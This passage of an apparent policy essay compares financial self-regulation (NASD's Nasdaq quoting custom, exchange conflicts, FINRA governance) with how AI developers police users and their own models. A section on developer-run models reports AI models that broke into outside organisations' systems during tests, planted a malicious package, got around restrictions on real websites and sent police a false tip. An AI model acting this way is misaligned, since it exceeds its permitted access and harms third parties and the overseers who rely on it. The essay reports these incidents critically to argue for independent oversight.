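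OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, up from about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. The increase could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection, and the totals don't show how many reports led the police to a child or an offender.

The rule on reporting child sexual abuse material is easier to apply than one about violence would be, because the material is usually illegal whatever the user intends to do with it, and hash-matching can identify known images. With a description of a shooting, the platform would have to judge whether the user is planning an attack, writing a novel or recounting a nightmare.

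Even so, the system has some of the same problems as bank reporting. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford, found that police struggled to tell urgent reports from the rest, partly because companies left out useful details. Innocent people get reported too. In 2022 the New York Times described a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the images. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

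The law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it, partly because if the government forced a company to search private messages, courts might treat the company as an agent of the state, and the search might need a warrant. A law on violent threats would face the same difficulty. If it required reports but not searches, a company could reduce its obligations by looking less carefully or by offering zero data retention more widely.

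### Where to set the threshold

With a high threshold, such as OpenAI's in 2025, a company makes few false reports, and police rarely visit people who were only venting. Most users can write freely, since only a fairly explicit plan gets them reported. But a high threshold misses people whose plans are months away or who leave out the details. Tumbler Ridge is the obvious example, and nobody can count the other cases because a company rarely learns what happened to a user it didn't report.

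Under a low threshold, such as Europe's reasonable suspicion, OpenAI would probably have reported Van Rootselaar, but it would also have to report many other people. So few users are planning an attack that most alerts are false, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and violent language is far more common than a strange purchase before a takeover. There would be far more reports if the rule also covered suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. One report for each of them every week would exceed the banks' annual total in about a month.

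Some reports to the police would do harm. In The Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024, about a fifth of the people killed showed signs of mental illness. An armed officer at the door can frighten a user who is already desperate, and that user will probably not confide in a chatbot again.

Some evidence suggests that a duty to report can backfire. After a California court ruled in 1976 that therapists must protect people their patients threaten, many states adopted similar duties. Griffin Edwards estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients stopped talking about violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Other differences between states could have affected this estimate, and the finding may not apply to chatbots, but it is a good reason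 to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in Canada also argues that the response can't simply be to make companies monitor private conversations and report them to the police.

A specialist body could receive reports at a lower threshold and pass on only the worrying ones. Britain has had a similar body since 2006, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police officers and mental health staff work together to assess people fixated on politicians and the royal family. A study of 100 early cases found that 86 of the people had a psychotic illness and more than half went into hospital, so for many of them medical care was more useful than prosecution.

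Such a body can also dismiss a dangerous person. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Staff closed the case each time, and a later review found they had done so too early, partly because he had no clear ideology. A body for chatbot reports would also hold a large collection of people's most disturbing private writing, which could chill speech almost as much as reporting straight to the police.

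The specialist body nonetheless looks like the best option for doubtful cases, as long as developers still call the police directly in an emergency. Its staff could read a conversation without the user's name and ask for the name only if they thought the risk was serious enough. Clinicians should have real influence over that decision. The law should forbid the body from passing on evidence of minor offences, or people will reasonably assume that anything they confess about drugs will reach the police.

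Penalties for failing to report a user need to be set as carefully as the threshold for reporting. If a company faces ruin whenever it fails to report someone who later kills, it will report nearly everyone, as the banks do, and lawsuits such as British Columbia's already encourage this. British regulators more often punish firms for poor systems than for one wrong judgement. In 2022, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup's London trading arm £12.6 million because its surveillance had large gaps. A regulator for AI developers could also judge their systems, by examining samples of the cases they reported and of those they decided not to report. It would need the developers' written reasons for not reporting. European brokers have to keep such a record, but in October 2025 American regulators told banks that they generally don't have to.

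## Conflicts of interest in policing one's own customers

An exchange earns its money from the traders it polices. If its analysts find that a firm paying $5 million a year in fees has been spoofing, a fair penalty may drive that firm to a competitor. An AI developer has the same problem with a customer that spends heavily on its models.

### Why a platform may police too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO that serves the interests of its members, such as brokers. The SRO chooses how often to investigate them for fraud and how to punish those it catches, and the brokers then compete for customers. In the model, the SRO investigates less often than customers would like, which benefits honest brokers as well as dishonest ones.

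For example, suppose a broker could steal $100 from the customer on any deal, but would lose both the $100 and his fee if the SRO investigated. The SRO investigates half of all deals. A broker who charges $40 earns $40 by being honest, but $140 half the time by stealing, or $70 on average. A sensible customer won't trust a broker who charges so little. Honesty pays as well as theft only once the fee reaches $100, so competition can't push the fee any lower. If the SRO investigated 80 per cent of deals, a dishonest broker would escape only a fifth of the time, and a fee of $25 would be enough to keep brokers honest.

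Customers also bear the cost of investigations, at $50 each. Suppose the government could do the job instead, but less efficiently, at $100 each.

| Who investigates | Share of deals | Broker's fee | Investigation cost per deal | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO, with no government threat | 50% | $100 | $25 | $125 |
| SRO, keeping the government out | 57% | about $75 | about $29 | about $104 |
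| Government | 80% | $25 | $80 | $105 |
| SRO, investigating as often as the government | 80% | $25 | $40 | $65 |

If the government takes over whenever that would save customers money, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) has to bring customers' cost below $105, which it can do by investigating 57 per cent of deals. Customers save about $21 a deal even though the government never investigates anyone. Brokers still earn three times what they would if the government took over.

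*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the model experimentally and got the results it predicts. An experiment can't show how large the effect is on a real exchange, but the model fits the Special Study's finding in the 1960s that SROs' policing weakened without a vigilant agency behind them. AI developers now face little such pressure because no agency is ready to take over policing their users.

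Competition between platforms can weaken policing further. Yadav (2019) argues in *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets* that an exchange keeps the gains from winning business but shares the losses from abuse with its competitors. The NYSE once handled about 80 per cent of trading in its listed shares. By 2019 its group of exchanges handled about 24 per cent of American share trading.

Suppose a manipulative firm pays an exchange $1 million a year, and its manipulation scares away investors who would have paid $3 million in fees across all trading venues. An exchange with the whole market would give up $3 million in fees to keep the firm's $1 million. An exchange with a fifth of the market would lose $600,000, so it would come out $400,000 ahead by tolerating the firm. Expelling the firm might not save the $600,000, because the firm could continue the manipulation from another venue.

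Yadav proposes making exchanges and their more lightly regulated competitors liable for failures of oversight. Exchanges' immunity currently limits such lawsuits, but in 2017 a federal appeals court let investors sue several exchanges for selling faster data to high-speed traders. It reasoned that the exchanges were acting as businesses, not regulators, when they sold the data.

An AI developer bears even less of the harm from misuse than an exchange with a small market share does, because the victims are often not its customers. Lawsuits such as those over Tumbler Ridge shift some of the cost back to the developer.

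### Reasons to police well anyway

An exchange has the records and employs people who understand them, so it can usually investigate more cheaply than a government agency. It also has a commercial interest in honest trading, because investors who expect to be cheated will go elsewhere. Fleckner (2006), in *Stock Exchanges at the Crossroads*, doubts that a shareholder-owned exchange would systematically neglect its market, since that would endanger the reputation its business depends on. He worries more that it would be too soft on itself and too hard on its competitors, perhaps without realising it.

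Reputation protects customers only if they can find out what an exchange or broker is doing. Investors can see a share price but not which alerts an exchange closed. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) argue in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that an SRO can also weaken reputational discipline. Customers can discipline a broker by leaving after poor results. This costs less than an investigation but sometimes punishes an honest broker who was unlucky, whereas an investigation punishes only actual fraud. In the model, brokers can gain from setting up an SRO to investigate them while their customers become worse off, because the investigations replace some of the punishment that customers would have inflicted.

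### Nasdaq's missing eighths

In the early 1990s, American share prices generally moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Dealers on Nasdaq, which NASD then both owned and regulated, mostly avoided odd eighths, quoting $20¼ or $20½ but not $20⅜. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was therefore usually at least 25 cents. At a 25-cent gap, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. A gap of one eighth would have cost $125.

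The SEC (1996) found that dealers quoted about 78 per cent of domestic shares above $10 on Nasdaq's main list only in even eighths of a dollar. There was no good economic reason for this. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public didn't see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same shares. About 85 per cent of the prices they posted there were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

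Dealers who broke the custom got angry phone calls, and some of their competitors refused to trade with them. One trader said that as a junior he had stopped narrowing the gap because he "wanted to be accepted".

NASD knew about the custom by June 1990, when members of its trading committee described it as an "ethic" and said that anyone who narrowed the gap could expect phone calls. The committee decided to leave the matter to a dealers' trade association. Two years later, a senior NASD executive wrote a memo describing the peer pressure and recommending that NASD protect dealers who offered better prices. NASD's top management received the memo but did not open an investigation.

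In May 1994 the press reported a study by two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, who had noticed that dealers rarely quoted many Nasdaq stocks in odd eighths of a dollar and suspected tacit collusion. NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit the two economists. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication of his findings for $1,000. The reason given in an internal memo was that poor results might generate bad publicity.

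NASD's committee structure created a conflict of interest. Before 1996, its staff needed permission from a district committee of industry members to bring a disciplinary case, and the same committee then judged it. Firms that made markets in Nasdaq shares also held most of the seats on the committees central to running the market. The subcommittee that studied the wide price gaps consisted entirely of such firms. NASD was also lax about other rules. In 1994 dealers reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late, about 40 times the rate on the NYSE.

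NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. Instead of paying a fine, it promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and surveillance, according to the SEC's (1996) announcement. The Justice Department sued the dealers separately. According to a notice on GovInfo, its complaint alleged that the quoting custom amounted to an agreement to fix prices, although investigators found no sign that all the dealers had met and expressly agreed to it. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

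### Growth, favourites and trading arms

The Chicago Stock Exchange's failure looks more like neglect than favouritism. Its trading grew quickly in the late 1990s, but its surveillance did not keep up. For more than three years it ran no checks for members who traded ahead of their customers' orders during the day. Until early 2001 it relied only on telephone complaints to discover dealers who refused to honour their prices on orders from other markets. One dealer broke that rule up to 76 times in a year and traded ahead of customers 37 times, and the exchange did not discipline him. SEC inspectors discovered the problems, according to the SEC's announcement of the 2003 settlement, published on Mondo Visione. The exchange earned fees from the extra trading immediately, but inspectors took years to notice that it had spent too little on policing that trading.

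A large customer can create a more direct conflict. The SEC reported in 2004 that one member had paid about 47 per cent of the transaction charges that NSX, a small exchange, collected in 2003. An exchange in that position can't expel the member without threatening its own survival.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) put one member firm's interests ahead of its duty to regulate. In February 2009 it received a complaint that an account at the firm might be breaking a rule on short selling, in which a trader sells shares he doesn't own and must deliver them within a few days. CBOE's investigators had no formal training in the rule, and the exchange had never checked that they had read it. They closed the case that year.

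In December 2009 the SEC began investigating the same firm. CBOE did not hand over information when the SEC asked for it, and its staff helped edit the firm's written argument against being charged, making some changes that were inaccurate and misleading. In 2013 CBOE agreed to pay $6 million, the first financial penalty the SEC had imposed on an exchange for failing as a regulator, according to Hedgeweek's *SEC charges CBOE for regulatory failures*. CBOE had also made special payments to only some members, which no rule allowed.

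Binance, the largest crypto exchange, was not an SRO, and no American regulator supervised how it policed its traders. In a 2023 complaint, the CFTC alleged that Binance had helped valuable American customers get around its own ban on American users and had promised its biggest customers prompt notice of police inquiries about their accounts. According to staff instructions quoted in the complaint, employees were not to tell such a customer outright to run, but to mention who had been investigating the account, because a big trader would take the hint. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to criminal charges that included failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

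The Wall Street Journal reported another case in May 2024. Binance's investigators had concluded that DWF Labs, a large trading client, had manipulated several tokens and made more than $300 million of wash trades in 2023. The department that looked after big clients objected. Binance decided the evidence was insufficient, kept the client, and dismissed the head of the investigating team. Binance denied tolerating manipulation, and DWF Labs denied the accusations. Outsiders can't judge the evidence, but a department responsible for keeping large clients happy should have no say in whether one of them cheated.

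The conflict is sharper when a platform trades on its own market. The SEC (2014) imposed $4.5 million in penalties on three NYSE exchanges and their affiliated broker for several breaches. The exchanges had used an account at the broker to take on and trade out of positions that arose from errors, though no rule permitted this. The broker also lacked adequate policies to stop it from misusing confidential information when it traded from that account. The crypto exchange FTX exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder, from the automatic controls that applied to other customers, and Alameda spent billions of dollars of those customers' money.

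Prediction markets now raise the same question, as Yang reported in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms*. Kalshi, for example, has an affiliate that trades on its exchange. This has a legitimate purpose, because a new market on next month's rainfall may attract no traders unless somebody offers to take the other side of their bets. But the affiliate profits when customers lose to it, and the exchange's staff can see customers' orders and may have to investigate a colleague. Kalshi has said its affiliate gets no special access, which is the right rule, but someone independent needs to check that Kalshi follows it.

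### Separating the police from the business

Most of the remedies are meant to keep people who earn money from traders out of decisions about punishing them. The simplest is to separate the staff. In 1996, NASD split itself into one subsidiary that regulated and another that ran Nasdaq, and the SEC ordered it to insulate its regulatory staff from members' commercial interests. Separation makes it harder for a sales manager to stop a case, but it protects less against financial pressure if the same parent company still sets both budgets. Fleckner proposed that the regulatory arm of a shareholder-owned exchange should report to the SEC instead of the exchange's board. That would make the staff more independent, but also close to government employees, even though a private company would still pay them.

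An independent committee can watch the budget and the staff's work. The Chicago settlement required a committee made up almost entirely of people with no significant business ties to the exchange, and it also required an outside consultant to review the exchange's surveillance. Committee members may meet only a few times a year, so they depend on what the staff tell them. They would probably notice that trading had doubled while the surveillance budget hadn't, but would be less likely to discover that CBOE's investigators had not read the rule they enforced.

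Rules on fines address the opposite temptation, to punish people for the money. FINRA accounts for its fines separately and restricts how it may spend them. Kalshi's promise to give its fines to a non-profit is stricter, because it rules out even using the money to cover Kalshi's regulatory costs. When an exchange expels a big trader, it usually loses much more in fees than it collects from the fine, and neither practice addresses that loss.

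An exchange can also pay FINRA to watch its market. FINRA has no stake in whether a particular trader stays on the exchange, which makes outsourcing one of the better remedies for favouritism. But the exchange is FINRA's customer and may choose a cheaper contract with fewer checks.

These arrangements reduce the pressure on staff, but staff still have to bring cases. The SEC warned in 2004 that even an SRO whose structure looks sound will fail if its staff are reluctant to regulate members.

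### FINRA's request to restore an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public governors on its board again, by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). FINRA's announcement of four new governors lists 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for its chief executive (FINRA). Under the proposal, the smallest permitted board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The largest would have ten, nine and the chief executive.

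Industry governors could also form a majority on the nominations, finance and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six. The public majority requirement dates from the 1996 settlement, so FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from that part of the order.

FINRA argues that the change would make the board more efficient, bring in more kinds of firms and make better use of their expertise. It says the main reason for the old rule ended in 2006, when NASD sold Nasdaq, because FINRA no longer owns the market whose dealers it regulates. Professional staff now decide which cases to bring, members no longer take part in judging them, and the SEC would still supervise everything.

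Some of this is persuasive. The old district committees did the most obvious damage at NASD, and FINRA is not proposing to revive them. People who have run a brokerage firm may also spot an unworkable rule before outsiders do.

But selling Nasdaq removed only one of NASD's two conflicts. The dealers on its committees in 1990 benefited from the missing eighths because they traded the shares, and they would have benefited whoever owned the market. FINRA's board still supervises the firms that would hold most of its seats, and it can weaken enforcement through budgets, appointments and rules without intervening in individual cases. The nominating committee is especially important because it proposes the public governors. An industry majority on that committee could give brokerage firms a large say in choosing the people meant to balance them. Expertise doesn't guarantee honesty either, since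 Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a Ponzi scheme.

PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, argued in its *FINRA Governance Review*, written before the new proposal, that FINRA's structure already let the industry exert substantial control despite the public majority. Earlier in 2026, a witness named Shaw told a House hearing that FINRA had chosen "securities industry appeasement" in its wider programme of rule changes. She suggested that FINRA was trying to survive lawsuits and a conservative plan to abolish it, according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. PIABA's members earn their living from claims against brokers, so they have an interest too. If Shaw is right, though, a threat from government can weaken an SRO as well as strengthen it. An SRO that fears abolition may need political support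 from its members, who rarely ask for tougher enforcement.

The SEC should probably refuse to allow an industry majority on FINRA's board. FINRA could get most of the expertise it wants by adding industry members to advisory committees, and it has not pointed to bad decisions that the public majority caused.

### AI developers' best customers

AI developers generally charge businesses by usage. A company that sends millions of abusive requests therefore brings in substantial revenue until the developer bans it, unless it pays with stolen cards.

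A few customers can provide a large part of a developer's revenue. In August 2025 VentureBeat reported that two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. There is no evidence that Anthropic treated either of them leniently. But an employee would find it much harder to argue for suspending such a customer than for suspending a student.

Some of that argument would be legitimate. Suspending a programming tool would cut off thousands of innocent users, so a developer may sensibly give the tool's owner a week to find the abusive ones. This makes favouritism hard to distinguish from prudence. Developers could make the distinction clearer by publishing the rate of violations they tolerate from customers of different sizes. If small businesses typically lose access after 50 confirmed violations per million requests and large ones after 500,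 the developer should have to explain the difference.

Big customers can also negotiate zero data retention, which leaves the developer with fewer records of the customers that may pay it most. Staff who assess misuse should have to approve these agreements, because salespeople gain from the contract and bear none of the risk.

The same separation should apply to bans. Sales staff can explain what a suspension would do to a customer's users, but they shouldn't vote on it, and the company should keep a written record of what they said. For the largest customers, a small committee that includes outsiders could make the final decision, as in Chicago. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff. If true, this suggests that the record should also show when an executive reverses a recommendation and why. That case didn't involve a large customer, but an unrecorded override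 would be just as hard to discover in one that did.

### When the developer's own model misbehaves

An exchange usually polices other people's conduct, but an AI developer also has to police its own product, which may do harm that no user asked for.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said everything was simulated, but a configuration error gave the models real internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository, where others could have downloaded it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had dismissed signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the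 models to hide what they had done in those four cases.

Two other developers, Meta and Google, have confirmed similar incidents (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

In October Anthropic reported a wider set of unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during its tests and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Usually the model had got around a restriction. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but stopped all its internal evaluations from using the live internet (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

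One of these actions shows why it is hard to leave such cases to the developer. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to discover the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

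The published accounts don't make clear when in the two months Anthropic noticed. If it noticed only near the end, it was watching its own models too loosely, much as the Chicago exchange failed to watch its dealers. If it knew for weeks before it called the police, the delay would be harder to excuse. A false tip can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, and only the police could check whether that had happened.

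Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these incidents and for describing some of them in unflattering terms. But it also ran the models, investigated the incidents, judged how serious they were and decided what to publish. NASD was in a similar position in 1994, when it commissioned research on its own market, and it made much worse choices. One honest disclosure gives outsiders some reason to trust a developer, but they can't see the incidents it decided were too minor to mention.

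The conflict will become more awkward as customers give AI agents longer tasks. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out what her competitors charge, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database. If the developer classes the break-in as misuse, it can ban her and report one more abusive user. If it blames a fault in the model, it may have to repair the model, warn other customers and pay the supplier. The right explanation will often be clear from the log, but the developer holds the log and has a financial reason to blame her.

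A sensible rule would send these cases to reviewers who had no part in building the model and give the customer the relevant part of the log. If a model has entered someone else's system, the developer should also notify the owner within a fixed number of days of finding out, even if the developer thinks the impact was minimal. Anthropic expects its users not to enter systems without permission, and an outside organisation suffers the same intrusion whether a user or a badly configured test caused it.

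### Bans that suit the platform

NASD was too lenient with dealers, but it was also too harsh with some of the traders who profited at their expense. It ran a computer system that automatically filled small investors' orders at the dealers' posted prices. Some quick traders used it to trade with dealers who were slow to update those prices, which the dealers hated. The SEC's 1996 report cited NASD's emphasis on enforcing rules against these traders as one sign that dealers had too much influence over discipline. NASD and its dealers also tended to blame the traders for the wide gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, but the gaps did not narrow in 1994 after NASD reduced the amount that dealers had to trade through the system.

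AI developers can likewise use access to their models against competitors. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the programming tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a rule, but said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

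Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, Wired reported. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use the service to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. Both companies may have been right, because a rule against building competing products can cover much ordinary testing if the developer reads it broadly.

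The bans on Chinese companies for distillation also respond to a real breach of the rules and obviously benefit the platform commercially. The benefit doesn't make the accusations false, but an outside reviewer would help the platform as much as the customer it banned, as in Kalshi's case against Matt Klein, who wanted to ban prediction markets.

An AI developer is under no general duty to supply its rivals. While customers have several good models to choose from, it would go too far to hold developers to the rules that limit an exchange's power to refuse access. A smaller step would be to separate commercial refusals from penalties. A developer that doesn't want to supply a competitor should say so and give the competitor perhaps 60 days to move its users elsewhere. An immediate ban for misuse should require evidence that the developer is willing to show to someone else.

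Small customers face a different risk. A person paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, and a free user may bring in nothing, so a few hours spent investigating a doubtful alert can cost more than the account is worth. The cheapest response is to ban these users quickly and answer their appeals slowly, while a company spending $5 million a year gets a phone call from its account manager. Developers can therefore be too lenient with large customers and too harsh with small ones, and a rising number of bans is almost no evidence that they are strict with the customers who bring in the most revenue.

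## What regulators can inspect

To judge how well a platform polices its users, an outsider has to see the alerts its staff closed and the cases they never opened. The SEC and CFTC can demand this information from an exchange. No agency has the same power over an AI developer's monitoring of its users, though several can now see part of what these companies do.

### How the SEC and CFTC watch an exchange

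Stock exchanges need the SEC's approval for most rule changes, but the CFTC gives futures exchanges more freedom. A futures exchange certifies that a new rule complies with the law, and the rule normally takes effect ten business days later unless the CFTC puts it on hold. A new contract can start trading the day after the exchange certifies it, so the CFTC may have to review a contract on Kalshi after people have already bought it.

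Both agencies can also read an exchange's records, including every order, without a warrant or permission from the traders involved. An examiner who notices a trader cancelling large orders every afternoon can check whether the exchange's software raised an alert and, if so, who reviewed it and why they closed it.

SEC staff inspected the main programmes of self-regulatory organisations every one to four years, and those of larger organisations more often, according to ThinkAdvisor's *GAO Tells SEC to Increase Oversight of SROs* (2008). They also made special inspections after a tip or to check whether an organisation had fixed an earlier problem. With up to four years between routine inspections, a lapse as long as the Chicago Stock Exchange's could fall entirely between two of them.

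The CFTC's main tool is the rule enforcement review. Its staff go through an exchange's investigation files from a past period, often a year. They check whether the audit trail was complete, whether investigations finished on time and whether penalties were large enough to deter misconduct, and then publish a report with recommendations. CFTC rules also require each exchange to review the size and workload of its compliance staff every year, which addresses what went wrong in Chicago.

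The agencies can also punish the exchange itself. They can suspend or revoke its registration, but closing a large exchange would hurt thousands of innocent traders, so the realistic penalties are fines and orders to hire consultants. The SEC's 2013 fine against CBOE was the agency's first of its kind in almost eighty years.

### Gaps in the SEC's own supervision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the SEC's supervision of self-regulatory organisations several times. In a report that ThinkAdvisor covered in January 2008, GAO asked the SEC to write down how its staff should inspect these organisations and to get better software for tracking whether the organisations acted on the SEC's recommendations. GAO later recorded that the responsible SEC office began using a new tracking system in July 2012.

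That year GAO found that the SEC reviewed some of FINRA's programmes regularly but gave others limited or no oversight. The SEC inspected FINRA's advertising and arbitration programmes less often than it had planned, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC’s Oversight of FINRA Could Be Better, GAO Says*. A later GAO review, *Securities Regulation*, was more favourable. It covered SEC examinations completed since fiscal year 2015, including five on governance, and made no recommendations.

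By December 2021 GAO had found new problems, described in *Securities Regulation* (2021). InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* reported that the SEC had no documented procedure for deciding which of FINRA's deficiencies to track, and no performance measures for its monitoring of FINRA. So if an inspector found a fault and FINRA promised to fix it, whether anyone checked might depend on which SEC staff were responsible.

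The SEC adopted performance measures in 2022 and reported meeting its goals, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024). One target concerned findings for which FINRA agreed to take corrective action. That is a weak measure because FINRA can agree to fix a problem without fixing it, and the target gives inspectors a reason to prefer findings that FINRA won't dispute. The measure also can't show how much misconduct FINRA missed.

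These reports are still more than anyone has for AI. They show Congress that a regulator with full legal powers can leave parts of its job undone for years, without making every detail public. GAO gave officials a sensitive version of its latest report in July 2024 and published a public version in November that left out the details the SEC wanted to protect.

### A smaller CFTC with more to supervise

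The CFTC spent much of 2026 writing rules for prediction markets. In June it proposed how it would decide whether a contract is in the public interest (PYMNTS, *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What's Allowed on Prediction Markets*, 2026). Gambling and financial businesses fiercely opposed the plan (Marquez, *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*, 2026).

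In October the agency published two more rules, both about the legal definition of a swap, a broad class of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. One excludes bets at licensed sportsbooks, and the other, still a proposal, would include event contracts (Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). The aim is to establish that prediction markets fall under the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction" and that states cannot regulate them, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. On December 3 the CFTC proposed protections for retail traders, including some on marketing and incentive programmes (AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026)).

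*CFTC Staffing Cuts and Market Oversight* (ReadWrite, 2026) reports that the CFTC has fewer employees and brings less enforcement. This matters more if the CFTC wins its argument with the states, because a state gambling regulator that suspected Kalshi of ignoring insiders would then have less power to investigate. Oversight would be left to the CFTC, whose workload is growing while it loses staff. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) goes further and accuses industry-friendly regulators of deliberately constraining themselves with red tape.

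An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, with a statutory right to inspect everything but not enough staff to read the files.

### Who can look inside an AI developer

An inspector might want access to a developer's monitoring system, to its users' conversations, or to both. Access to the system would show how many alerts it raises, what score triggers one, how often it is wrong, and how many people review the results. The distinction hardly matters at an exchange, but chats are private, and an inspector can learn a lot from the system alone. For example, if a developer reports 60,000 alerts a month and 20 full-time reviewers, each reviewer must clear 150 alerts in every eight-hour working day, or one every three minutes or so, which is reason enough to doubt the reviews without reading any chats.

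The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information in October, and formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Those cases concern AI agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. It is unclear whether the Commission can use its powers in these cases, because the Act exempts research and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these tests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

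The Act covers the monitoring of users only indirectly. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Commission's code of practice lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one way to do this. An inspector could therefore ask for evidence that a classifier for biological weapons works. Questions about romance scams would be harder to justify, and the Act gives inspectors no general right to read chats.

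Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the gravest risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026). New York adds an oversight office, and Illinois, which acted in July 2026, adds an audit (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

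The Illinois audit is the most useful of these for judging surveillance. It is mandatory, and an independent third party must conduct it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If a developer's framework relies on classifiers to stop people making weapons, an auditor has reason to ask how well those classifiers work.

But these laws deal with catastrophes. California's covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack at Tumbler Ridge would fall below that threshold, and so would most of what a developer's monitoring team handles, such as fraud, stalking and threats against one person.

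The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to federal securities law because both require disclosure and leave the public to judge. But the SEC takes that approach with companies that sell shares. It regulates exchanges much more strictly and sends people to read their files, so the Illinois law is light by comparison. The state laws may not last in their present form, since KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them.

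### Testers without legal powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has occasionally tested safeguards too. In 2025 Anthropic let CAISI and its British counterpart attack the company's classifiers, then fixed the weaknesses they found. Such a test shows whether a determined person can get a forbidden answer, but not what the company's staff do with an alert.

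One proposal would make CAISI's tests compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The SEC faces similar deadlines for exchanges' rule changes, but missing one matters less because the SEC can still inspect the exchange later.

The US government can also get AI companies to cooperate informally. In June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). On September 29 six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants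 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that President Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Congress gave the exchanges a similar responsibility in 1934, but it also gave the SEC power to punish exchanges that failed to police themselves.

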